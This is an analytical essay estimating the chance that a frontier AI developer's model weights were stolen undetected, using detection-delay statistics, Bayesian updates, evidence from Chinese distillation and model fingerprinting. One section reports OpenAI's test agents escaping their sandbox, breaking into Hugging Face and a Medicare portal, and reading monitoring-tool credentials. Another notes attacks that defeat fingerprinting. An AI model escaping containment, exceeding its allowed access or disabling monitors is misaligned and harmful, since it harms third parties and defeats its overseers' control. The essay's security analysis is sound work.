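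Suppose a developer would eventually find 80% of the intruders who steal its weights, and in 60% of those cases would also learn that the weights were stolen. It would then know about 48% of thefts. In another 32%, it would know that someone had broken in but not that they had taken the weights, and in the remaining 20% it would know of neither. The never-noticed fraction for thefts is therefore 52%, although the developer misses only 20% of the thieves. A developer that has found an intruder near its weights should sharply raise its estimate of the probability that the weights were stolen, even if the investigation finds no evidence of copying.

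Dwell time can also overstate how long a theft goes unnoticed, because it starts when the intruder gets in and the theft may come much later. If an intruder takes 80 days to reach the weights and the developer finds the break-in on day 122, the theft has stayed secret for only 42 days. Copying terabytes slowly also gives the developer more time to notice. If detection takes 176 days on average, a thief who needs 60 days to move the file has about a 29% chance of being caught before finishing. Being caught partway counts as a failed theft, so it lowers the theft rate rather than shortening the detection delay.

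Espionage dwell times may understate how long a quick theft would stay hidden. They come largely from spies who wanted continuing access to email or networks, and an intruder who stays for months keeps giving the victim chances to notice. A thief who wants a single file can leave as soon as they have it.

### How soon OpenAI noticed its own agents

Two incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how quickly a leading developer notices unexpected activity leaving its network. In both, OpenAI was training or testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) when the agents broke into other organisations' computers.

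The larger incident involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment with no direct internet access, according to its technical report. The agents found flaws in a server that supplied them with software, and reached the internet through it on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and took passwords and four private code repositories.

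Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The attackers were OpenAI's own agents, but OpenAI did not yet know this. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer asking whether its data was safe, an exchange Willison highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual requests concerning identities and permissions inside its own systems, not about the internet traffic. It made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

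OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs. Agents first used the server to reach the internet on 26 May, and around that time one of OpenAI's teams noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network, but the staff on call let the test continue. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and tests resumed on 7 July, but the agents escaped again within about a day.

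The other incident took much longer to discover. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI found out in mid-August, while reviewing older activity because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. The government had not noticed the intrusion itself. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why its systems missed it.

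| Incident | Start | Discovery by OpenAI | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 July, internet access | 19 July, first alert; 20 July, link to Hugging Face | 11 to 12 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June, break-in | Mid-August, review of old records | About 8 weeks |

A state spy would probably go unnoticed for longer than the agents did, since the agents made little effort to hide from people. They crashed a server, created 22 administrator accounts and left hundreds of messages for each other in places that OpenAI could search. OpenAI could find the Medicare intrusion two months later because it had records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, whereas no developer would have a spy's written reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors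 of its security monitoring tool. The agents stumbled on these credentials, but a spy would look for them deliberately and might be able to use them to stop the tool from detecting the intrusion.

But two differences would make a theft of weights easier to notice. The agents were working in an environment built for hacking tests, where staff expect strange behaviour. The same behaviour on a server that holds weights should cause more concern. The agents also moved little data. The largest single download that OpenAI describes was 731 megabytes, and a two-terabyte model would be more than 2,700 times as large.

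OpenAI has since added monitors that read its models' reasoning, and says they would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Those monitors won't help against a human thief. OpenAI is also adding decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them and alarms for unusual volumes of outgoing data, which could catch a human or an AI thief.

### From a delay to a probability

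We can now calculate the expected number of undetected thefts from the theft rate μ, the number of years T in which thieves could have stolen the model, and the mean delay m before the developer discovers a theft, counting only thefts it eventually discovers.

Consider a theft that happened a years ago. With probability q, the developer will never notice it. With probability 1 − q it will notice eventually, and if every day brings the same chance of discovery, the chance that it hasn't done so yet is e^(−a/m). The chance that the theft is still unnoticed today is therefore q + (1 − q)e^(−a/m). Adding this up over all the moments in the past T years at which a theft could have happened, and multiplying by μ, gives the expected number of unnoticed thefts:

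μ[qT + (1 − q)m(1 − e^(−T/m))]

The qT part counts thefts that nobody will ever find, and it keeps growing. The other part counts thefts that the developer will find but hasn't yet. It levels off because, after a while, the developer discovers old thefts about as fast as new ones happen.

If thefts happen independently, the chance of at least one unnoticed theft is 1 − e^(−N), where N is the expected number of unnoticed thefts. The espionage median of 122 days to detection implies a mean, m, of about 0.48 years if detection times are exponentially distributed. At 0.2 thefts a year over two years, N is 0.095 and the chance is 9% if every theft is eventually noticed (q = 0). If half are never noticed (q = 0.5), N is 0.247 and the chance is 22%.

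| Delay | q = 0 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 14 days (all intrusions) | 1% | 10% | 19% | 26% |
| Median of 122 days (espionage) | 9% | 16% | 22% | 28% |
| Mean of 393 days (BRICKSTORM) | 17% | 21% | 25% | 29% |

The delay before developers discover a theft matters a great deal if they eventually find every theft. If they never find half of them, it hardly matters whether they find the rest in two weeks or a year. Security firms measure the delay, but nobody measures what share of thefts developers never find.

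The gap grows over time. After five years, assuming the espionage delay, the chance is still 9% if q is zero, but it reaches 42% if q is 0.5.

The same method shows that keeping logs longer lowers the chance of an unnoticed theft. Suppose a developer can discover thefts only from its logs, and would discover every one, with a median delay of 122 days, if it kept the logs indefinitely. If it deletes them after 90 days, it will never discover a theft that it hasn't noticed by then. The chance of an unnoticed theft after two years is then 22%, compared with 10% if it keeps the logs for a year.

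Bayes' formula gives almost the same result as the 22% above. At 0.2 thefts a year, the prior for at least one theft in two years is 33%. With the espionage delay and q = 0.5, the developer would by now have noticed 38% of thefts on average. Putting these two figures into the formula gives 23%. The 22% already leaves out the thefts that the developer would have noticed, so the developer shouldn't lower it again for having noticed none. Years without a noticed theft are a reason to lower μ instead.

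The weakest assumption is that the chance of discovery is the same every day. With a median time to discovery of 122 days, it implies that only about one theft in 4,000 stays secret for four years. Klaus Fuchs's spying on the Manhattan Project stayed secret for about that long, and it seems unlikely that such a famous case was also so rare. Discovery probably gets harder with time, as logs expire and staff leave. For a two-year plan, a theft that will be discovered in 20 years is effectively the same as one that is never discovered, so a long tail of slow discoveries has much the same effect as a higher q.

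For a state thief and a developer at SL2 or SL3, any q from about 0.3 to 0.8 seems defensible. The CIA's experience supports a value near the top of that range, and the difficulty of moving terabytes unseen supports a lower one. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.8 with the other inputs unchanged raises the chance of an unnoticed theft from 17% to 29%. Doubling the theft rate has a larger effect, raising the chance from 22% to 39% at q = 0.5.

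### Would the US government know within a month?

In AI 2027, China steals the leading US developer's best model in early 2027. Dean expects the US government to find out within a month, and expects the discovery to help persuade it to step in and strengthen the developer's security. He offers no data to support the one-month estimate.

Mandiant's figures suggest that it is optimistic to expect a theft to be discovered within 30 days. With the espionage median of 122 days, the chance is about 16% if victims eventually find every intruder, and 8% if half of all thefts are never discovered. With BRICKSTORM's mean of 393 days, the chance is 7% even if victims eventually find every intruder. Discovery within 30 days is likely, at 77%, only with the 14-day median for all intrusions, which includes intrusions by gangs that announce themselves.

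Dean could reply that the government doesn't depend on the developer's alarms, because it has its own spies and intercepts and would be watching China's AI programme closely by 2027. Copying a whole model in under two months is also easier to detect than reading email for a year. These are good reasons to expect faster discovery than in an average espionage case, but US codebreakers needed years to identify Fuchs. Dean was also describing one possible future in April 2025, and an undiscovered theft would not have pushed the government to act in his story.

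Using the month as a general rule would be a mistake. If developers learned of every theft after a month on average, the chance of an unnoticed theft after two years at 0.2 thefts a year would be less than 2%, and most plans could ignore it. The same theft rate gives 22% with the espionage delay and a q of 0.5. Assuming one month therefore removes most of the estimated risk, without any evidence that governments find stolen models that quickly.

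## What a rival's behaviour reveals about a hidden theft

After a thief copies a model's weights out of a developer's network, the thief holds most of the remaining evidence. Outsiders can still examine the models that a rival releases, and Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best ones. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) could not determine whether DeepSeek, one of these companies, had stolen a model's weights, but considered it unlikely given the lack of secondary indicators.

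### The argument from the lag

The fuller argument that no theft has happened has three premises:

1. A rival that held the weights of a leading US model would use them.
2. That use would show in the rival's public models.
3. The rival's public models still trail the leading US models.

If a thief were certain to use the stolen weights, and that use were certain to show, then seeing no signs of it would rule out a theft. Neither is certain, so multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that outsiders would see signs of a theft. If a thief has an 80% chance of using the weights and any use has a 70% chance of showing, outsiders would see signs of 56% of thefts, and seeing none would lower a 25% prior to about 13%. If both chances were only 30%, outsiders would see signs of 9% of thefts, and seeing none would lower the prior only to 23%.

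The first premise is fairly safe, because a state that stole a model would probably want to run it. The main doubt is whether it has enough computing power. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes China's deficit in computing power as large and growing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites an estimate that the United States controls about 74% of the global total. That shortage could stop China from offering a stolen model to hundreds of millions of people, but a hacking unit needs far less computing power. About 15 of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, could hold a two-terabyte model, though running it would take some extra memory.

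The second premise is much weaker. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists several uses for a stolen model, and those that suit a state best are private. A state could remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons development, or steal an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research. It would gain little from selling access, since the original developer could probably charge less. Publishing the weights would reveal the theft and damage the state's diplomatic relations.

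An intelligence service also has reasons to hide a stolen model from its own country's companies. Every engineer who knows about the copy could leak it, and a company might release a model that the victim could recognise. Exposure would prompt US developers to tighten their security, making the next theft harder. If the service used the model only for hacking, outsiders would see more or better intrusions, which they could easily attribute to the AI tools that everyone now has. If it used the model for research, the benefit might appear only as slightly faster progress over a year or two.

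Parts of the Chinese state use ordinary Chinese models, but this is weak evidence that no Chinese spy agency has a stolen one. According to CNAS, a military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system powered by DeepSeek. A spy agency with a stolen model would be unlikely to share something so secret with a different unit that works with an outside contractor.

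A better defence is that China's companies and armed forces overlap. Cheung argues in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that Chinese policy deliberately removes the boundary between civilian laboratories and the defence establishment. If the government wants its companies to catch up, an agency with a stolen model will come under pressure to share it with them. The longer a rival's public models go without a suspicious improvement, the less likely it is that a company has had a copy all along.

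Chinese models have trailed US ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. But a company using an older stolen model would trail too. If an agency stole a US model in January and a company took until August to build it into its own release, that release might be only as good as the January model. The lag is therefore much weaker evidence against the theft of an earlier model than against the theft of the newest one.

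The gap also varies between skills. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models. They cited a US developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release only five months earlier, so ordinary customers had no access to its answers.

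A rival that quickly matches a restricted model is somewhat more likely to have stolen it. If a match within five months were 60% likely after a theft and 40% likely without one, seeing it would raise a 25% prior probability of theft to 33%. However, Zhipu could have reached that level through its own research and by learning from other US models. CNAS describes a similar difficulty in interpreting Chinese models that come close to US ones in programming but lag on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would a decision to concentrate on commercially useful skills.

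### Six companies and billions of tokens

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber agency CISA and the FBI published an advisory on how Chinese companies distil US models. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly spread the requests over pools of paid accounts and used middlemen known as transfer stations to hide their location. The agencies said Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

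CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that the agencies called distillation "the critical core" of how these companies develop models, rather than a supplement. China's embassy in Washington called the US claims a deliberate attack on the country's progress in AI. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's AI development reflected its own scientific strength, and told the US to stop making unfounded accusations.

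Some people who train models also doubt that distillation matters as much as the agencies claim. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes that developers mostly use distilled data to get a model started, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. Beren's company, Zyphra, distils models because that is much cheaper than paying human experts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, so using them well is a research problem.

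This disagreement affects what we can infer about theft from distillation. If the companies depend on distilled answers, one that obtained the weights could switch to a better source, and we would expect it to collect fewer distilled answers. If distilled answers are just a cheap extra, the company might keep collecting them with or without the weights.

### Would a company with the weights still distil?

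A company that already had a model's weights would have much less reason to distil the model through fraudulent accounts. CNAS describes one network that operated more than 20,000 such accounts at once. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that a model remains a black box to a company that distils it. US developers hide much of their models' step-by-step reasoning from customers, but someone running a stolen copy can read all of it and has no account for the developer to close.

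A company that had stolen a model might still query the developer's service to save computing power, since US data centres do the work of answering its requests. This explanation is weak for the amounts of text disclosed so far. Anthropic says three companies exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude, which Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At RAND's 2024 figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, producing that text with a stolen copy would cost $2 million at most. Newer models may cost more to run, and the companies probably extracted far more than anyone detected, but generating the text themselves still looks affordable for large companies.

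A more convincing reason for a company to keep distilling after a theft is that a stolen copy gets old. When Anthropic released a new model during one of MiniMax's distillation campaigns, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to CNAS. Moonshot distilled 18 US models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. A company that had stolen one of those models would still want answers from the other 17. It might also keep distilling as cover, because a sudden stop could make US developers suspicious.

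We can combine these considerations into a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if there was a theft, divided by the chance of seeing it if there wasn't. Suppose distillation on this scale is 70% likely with a theft and certain without one, so the ratio is 0.7. A prior of 25% that there was a theft then falls to (0.25 × 0.7) / (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 1), or about 19%.

The 70% is a guess, but even large changes to it leave the estimate well above zero:

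| Chance of distillation on this scale, given a theft | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 23% |
| 70% | 0.7 | 19% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 14% |
| 30% | 0.3 | 9% |

These figures treat the thief as a single actor, but a state agency could hold the weights without the companies knowing, and the companies would then go on distilling as if nobody had stolen anything. The US agencies believe Beijing probably knows about the distillation, and CyberScoop reports that they say China's leaders tacitly encourage it but don't direct it. That suggests the companies decide for themselves how to obtain training data and may not know what the intelligence services have.

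Suppose half of the 25% prior is for a theft known only to a state agency, and half is for a theft that gives a company the weights. If a company with the weights had a 40% chance of distilling on this scale, the overall chance of such distillation given a theft would again be 70%.

| Possibility | Prior | Chance of distillation on this scale | After counting the distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 75% | 100% | 81% |
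| Only a state agency has the weights | 12.5% | 100% | 13.5% |
| A company has the weights | 12.5% | 40% | 5.4% |

The total is still 19%, but nearly all of the change comes from the companies. The probability that only an agency has the weights rises slightly, because another explanation has become less likely. Even proof that no company has a copy would lower the total only to about 14%. The lag in public models is also evidence about the companies, so it can't lower the total any further than that.

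An analyst who thinks agencies seldom share stolen models should lower their estimate even less. If they start with a 20% probability that an agency secretly holds a copy and a 5% probability that a company has one, the distillation lowers the total probability of theft from 25% to just under 23%.

If US developers blocked most distillation and a Chinese company still kept pace, the estimated probability of theft could rise. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that better defences would make distilled models a fragile foundation, as quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The company's progress would then need another explanation, which could be better research or stolen weights.

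### Comparing a suspect model with the original

If a rival publishes a model's weights, the original developer can use a comparison called fingerprinting to check whether the model is a modified copy of its own. One method works because training normally starts from random numbers. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, devised statistical tests of whether two models started from independent sets of random numbers. Across all 210 pairs among 21 public models, the tests correctly identified every related pair. They still worked when someone had trained one of the models much further.

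The tests by Zhu and colleagues are valid whatever data the two models trained on, which makes them useful for distinguishing theft from distillation. A model that starts from new random numbers and learns from Claude's answers should count as independent of Claude, but a disguised copy should not.

Other methods can mistake similar training for a common origin. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, gave the same 200 questions to seven unrelated models and compared the numbers they computed internally. An existing method classes two models as unrelated if their similarity score is below 0.5, but every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80. Versions of the seven models with random weights mostly scored lower, so the shared design explains only part of the similarity. Training on similar data for similar tasks probably explains much of the rest.

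Tang and colleagues instead recorded how strongly each layer changes a model's internal numbers and how those changes develop from layer to layer. Their method distinguished related models from unrelated ones even after the kinds of editing a thief might try. Each resulting fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 megabytes, so a developer could perhaps give one to an outside auditor without handing over the weights. But the auditor would still need access to the suspect model's internals.

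A rival that only sells access to its model is much harder to check. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on the rival's model. But a thief that runs the model on its own servers can filter or rewrite the answers. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that got past ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. *iSeal* (2025) proposes an encrypted fingerprint that passed every check under attacks that reduced the success rate of earlier methods to zero. A determined state would still have time to develop new attacks.

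A thief can also avoid a match by training a new model, starting from random weights, on the stolen model's answers. Fingerprinting would correctly show that the new model's weights are not a copy, even though the thief couldn't have built it this way without the stolen model.

Developers could try to identify the teacher instead, which *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) treats as separate from tracing a model's weights. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), it is quite difficult to tell from a finished model alone whether it learned from another. Comparing it with an earlier version makes this easier, but many models have already learned from one another. Even a clear answer would not show whether the company got the teacher's outputs through paid accounts or from a stolen copy. The same applies to the US Treasury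 secretary's claim, cited by Cheung, that the government has found watermarks from US models in many Chinese ones.

A developer that has checked every Chinese model with published weights and found no match can nearly rule out that any of them is a lightly modified copy of its own model. Few outsiders can repeat the check, because it requires the original weights. No fingerprinting method can test a model that an intelligence service runs on a private server.

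### What only governments may see

Governments may have evidence about such a server. They can intercept messages, recruit people inside a foreign agency and trace large purchases of computing power. Writers at the University of Virginia suggested watching power consumption, materials and staffing for signs that a company uses banned chips. Similar signs might reveal a secret AI project.

Such purchases can be hard to hide. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* describes a smuggling case in which a Houston businessman admitted exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. But a company training its own models would want those chips just as much as one that had stolen a model, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. A spy agency that needed only a few dozen chips could probably take them from an existing data centre.

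Human sources can reveal much more. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave French intelligence thousands of documents about a large Soviet programme to steal Western technology. France shared them with the United States, which reportedly used the information to feed the programme flawed designs. Such a plan would have failed if the United States had announced what it knew. A government that discovers that a model has been stolen may likewise keep quiet, to exploit the discovery or to protect its source.

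States also work hard to hide what they have gained from spying. During the Second World War, Britain read many German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine. Before attacking a supply convoy found this way, British forces often sent a plane to be seen over it, so that the Germans would think the plane had found it. German investigators looked into the losses more than once and concluded that Enigma was still secure. Britain kept the secret until the 1970s.

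Distillation could serve as a cover story for someone with stolen weights. If a Chinese company suddenly released a much better model, most US observers would assume that it had trained on more of another model's answers. Cheung notes that Chinese developers already have a motive to hide distillation, because it undermines the country's claim to technological self-reliance. Stolen weights would be even more embarrassing. Cheung also describes work by military-linked researchers on removing watermarks while keeping what a model has learned from its teacher.

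We can't tell from known cases how often such concealment works, but hiding a theft limits how much the thief can gain from it. Britain sometimes had to forgo an attack to avoid revealing its source, and an agency that withholds a stolen model from its country's companies gives up much of the model's commercial value.

Having heard of no theft of model weights should therefore be stronger evidence for a US official with full access to intelligence than for the public. The November House report has a classified annex, but outsiders can't tell whether it mentions theft. Suppose US intelligence would learn of half of all thefts and announce one in five of those. An official with full access who started with a 25% probability of theft and has heard of none should lower it to 14%. A member of the public, who would hear of only one theft in ten, should lower the same estimate to 23%.

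## How a developer or a government can arrive at a number

A developer or a government that needs a number could start with public forecasts about stolen weights. Several exist, but small groups made all the current ones, and most concern events other than an undetected theft.

### Published forecasts

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two open questions on the subject. The broader one, *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier ...*, covers thefts and leaks before 2030. The other, *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July ...*, is about whether OpenAI's agents took any of the company's weights during the Hugging Face break-in. Manifold has a market on an announced theft and a newer one, *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a ...*, on a single suspect. Dean's security forecast for AI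 2027 used a poll of 27 people at an AI security workshop in Berkeley.

| Forecast | Date | Contributors | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's poll | November 2024 | 27 | A state "will most likely" steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 78% agree |
| Metaculus | December 2024 | 6 | Someone steals or leaks the weights of any AI system of a frontier developer before 2030 | 65% |
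| Manifold | December 2025 | Very few | The public learns before 2030 that a Russian actor stole frontier weights | 50% |
| Manifold | May 2026 | Apparently 36 | One of four developers discloses a theft by cyberattack before 2027 | 41% |
| Metaculus | September 2026 | 14 | Someone confirms before 2027 that the agents took OpenAI weights | 7% |

The 78% is the share of participants who agreed with a statement, not the probability of a theft. Someone who puts the chance at 55% and someone who is certain would both agree that a theft will "most likely" happen. If the 21 people who agreed put the chance at 60% on average, the four who were neutral at 50% and the two who disagreed at 20%, the group's average would be 56%. The participants had also chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, so they may worry about theft more than other security professionals do.

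A forecast for the whole industry up to 2030 also sounds more alarming than the same belief about one developer over two years. If each of five developers faces 0.028 thefts a year, at least one theft within about five years is just more likely than not, but the chance that a particular developer loses its weights within two years is only about 5%. On the same assumptions, the 65% forecast on Metaculus implies 0.042 thefts a year per developer. But the six forecasters may have been thinking only of thefts that become public. If one theft in five becomes public, the total rate is 0.21 a year per developer.

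When a question requires an announcement, its answer depends on three probabilities:

chance of an announced theft = chance of a theft × chance that the developer discovers it in time × chance that the developer discloses it

Suppose developers discover half of all thefts in time and disclose 40% of those. Even if a theft were certain to happen, the chance of an announcement would then be only 20%. Manifold's 41% would make sense only if its traders expected several thefts or much more openness from developers. The price may also mean very little, since one order for 78 units of play money moved it from 43% to 40%. A low price would not be reassuring either, because under the same assumptions a price of 5% could still mean a 25% chance of theft.

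The question about OpenAI's agents also requires confirmation, but a theft by them would be easier to confirm than a theft by a spy because OpenAI has detailed records of what the agents did. The agents were certainly skilled enough to attempt a theft. They exploited at least three previously unknown security flaws, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The 50% price for Russia is hard to take seriously. Someone would have to steal a model, and the theft would have to be discovered, disclosed and publicly blamed on Russia, yet the price is not much lower than the 65% that Metaculus forecasters gave for any theft or leak. The market's creator does make a good case that Russia has a motive, since it can't make its own AI chips and so would gain a lot from a model that someone else had paid to train.

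Fifty-seven forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) gave a 1% chance that a leak or hack would make the weights of Meta's OPT-175B public by 2023. That did not happen, though another Meta model, LLaMA, leaked about two months after the question closed. A secret theft of OPT-175B would not have changed the answer, so the result is no evidence that forecasters can predict such thefts.

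Forecasters also borrow from one another. One Manifold trader defended a low estimate partly by pointing out that the AI 2027 scenario has China stealing a model in early 2027, not 2026. The scenario's security forecast relied partly on workshop polls, so someone who treated the polls, the scenario and the market as three independent pieces of evidence would count some of the same opinions more than once.

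Dean's second poll, of about ten people in January 2025, may be more useful because it covered some of the inputs. On average, participants gave a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top AI researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government had selected staff to avoid this. That implies a rate of about 0.36% per person, close to the 0.5% that Dean assumed. They also gave a 46.9% chance, slightly below even, that the US government would learn within a month of a theft in 2027. Dean started from that figure, raised it slightly because his scenario has the government paying closer attention by then, and so assumed that it would find out within the month.

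### A worked estimate

None of these forecasts gives the probability of an undetected theft from one developer, so a developer or government has to calculate it. The formula for delayed discovery uses the theft rate μ, the fraction q of thefts that are never noticed, and the usual delay before a developer finds a theft. The three sets of inputs below are for a model that has existed for two years, and they set the delay at 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage.

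| Set | One way to arrive at the theft rate | μ | q | Chance of an undetected theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One serious attempt every five years, 10% succeed | 0.02 | 0.3 | 2% |
| Middle | One serious attempt a year, 20% succeed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 22% |
| High | Two serious attempts a year, 30% succeed | 0.6 | 0.7 | 60% |

All of these inputs are assumptions, because RAND's scores don't determine the success rates and nobody has published the number of attempts. The high set of inputs is close to the limit of what the public record allows. If developers never notice 70% of thefts, 15 lab-years without a known theft are compatible with up to 3/(15 × 0.3), or 0.67, thefts a year.

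If the three sets are equally likely to be right, the chance of an undetected theft is the average of the three results, or 28%. The developer has noticed no theft in those two years, which would happen 98% of the time under the low set, 86% under the middle one and 76% under the high one. The weights therefore shift from a third each to 38%, 33% and 29%, which lowers the estimate from 28% to 26%. The change is small because even under the high set the developer would usually have noticed nothing.

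To see which input matters most, we can start from the middle set and change one input at a time:

| Input | Lower value | Higher value | Range of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft rate μ | 0.02 | 0.6 | 2% to 52% |
| Age of the model | 1 year | 3 years | 13% to 29% |
| Never-noticed fraction q | 0.3 | 0.7 | 17% to 27% |
| Delay before discovery | Median of 14 days | Mean of 393 days | 19% to 25% |

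The theft rate, μ, matters far more than anything else, mainly because its range is wide. Its highest value is 30 times its lowest, while the highest q is a little over twice the lowest. An analyst would learn more from narrowing μ to between 0.1 and 0.3 than from finding out q exactly.

The model's age is the only known input in the table. With the middle set of inputs, a model that finished training three months ago has about a 4% chance of having been stolen without detection. This assumes that each theft starts without existing access to the network, but a spy who is still inside after stealing the previous model could take the new one on its first day.

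The equal weights are also a choice. Someone who gives the low set 60%, the middle one 30% and the high one 10% gets 14% before accounting for the fact that no theft has been noticed. Reversing the weights gives 43%. Anyone who publishes a single figure should publish the weights too, because readers may agree with all three calculations and still disagree about which set is most likely.

### Who holds which evidence

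A developer and its government could both do better than these guesses, but they have different evidence.

| Input | What the developer has | What the government has |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Logs of the attempts it noticed | Foreign intelligence, and classified data on attacks against other organisations |
| Chance of success | Details of its own defences, results of security tests, a list of staff with access | Knowledge of what foreign attackers can do |
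| Never-noticed fraction | Results of test thefts, how long it keeps logs | Past cases in which it learned of a theft before the victim did |
| Use of a stolen copy | The original weights, for comparison with a suspect model | Intercepted messages, human sources |

The government's evidence may be more useful because it concerns the number of attempts. If intelligence showed that states made a serious attempt on the developer once every five years instead of once a year, the middle estimate would fall from 22% to 5%. If it showed three attempts a year, the estimate would rise to 52%.

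Of the inputs, q is the one the developer can learn most about, by staging thefts of a dummy weights file. If its security staff notice eight of ten staged thefts, setting q to 0.2 lowers the middle estimate to 14%. If they notice only two, setting q to 0.8 raises it to 29%. The conversion is rough because staff who miss a theft during a test might have found it months later.

But the developer's evidence is easier to get. The developer could run the test next week, whereas an intelligence agency may never find a source inside a foreign service. An agency that reports no theft attempts may also have no way of detecting them, so it needs to say whether it could have seen any.

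Neither a developer nor a government can do the whole calculation alone, because the government doesn't know how many people at the company can open the weights, and the company doesn't know whether a foreign leader has ordered their theft. The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China includes recommendations on sharing threat information. To help with this estimate, information would have to go both ways. Some company staff would need security clearances, or the government would have to pass on a summary, such as a range for the number of theft attempts, without revealing how it knows.

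### Reasons to shade the number

A developer has reasons to report a low probability. A high one could worry customers and investors, invite regulation, and be quoted in a lawsuit if a theft later came to light. Some companies may avoid making an estimate at all because of the legal risk.

A developer can also benefit from a high number, such as when it wants the government to help pay for security or to restrict Chinese competitors. Within the same company, a head of security asking for a larger budget might give a higher figure than a research director whose staff would lose access to the weights.

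Officials have mixed motives as well. An intelligence agency may have a source to protect, and a government negotiating with the suspected thief may prefer not to know about a theft. But an agency that counters Chinese spying gets more money if the threat looks serious, and legislators who want tougher policies toward China can also use a high estimate. The House committees' report compares Chinese AI models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through US networks before the government decided to pay for its removal. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's findings draw partly on classified briefings, which outsiders can't check.

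An estimate can be right even if its source has a motive to exaggerate, but statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Examples are a high estimate that a company volunteers just before selling shares, or a counterintelligence agency's statement that a threat is smaller than people think. A reassuring statement from the same company deserves less weight, unless it comes with test results. It would also help if the developer and the government each wrote down their inputs before seeing the other's, so that neither could adjust them to reach a convenient answer.

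### Congress asks for the data

On 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for some of the missing evidence. His letter requested data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, and details of their defences. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story, reports his warning that China could wipe out the US lead in AI by stealing an advanced model's weights. The companies did not immediately comment, and no reply from any of them appears to be public.

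Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent nine questions to nine companies in April. Their questions included whether each company believed it could robustly protect its weights from Chinese attackers, and how many people had direct or indirect privileged access to the weights. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) reproduces the letter, which requested answers by 26 May, though Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) gives the deadline as 20 May. No answers appear to be public.

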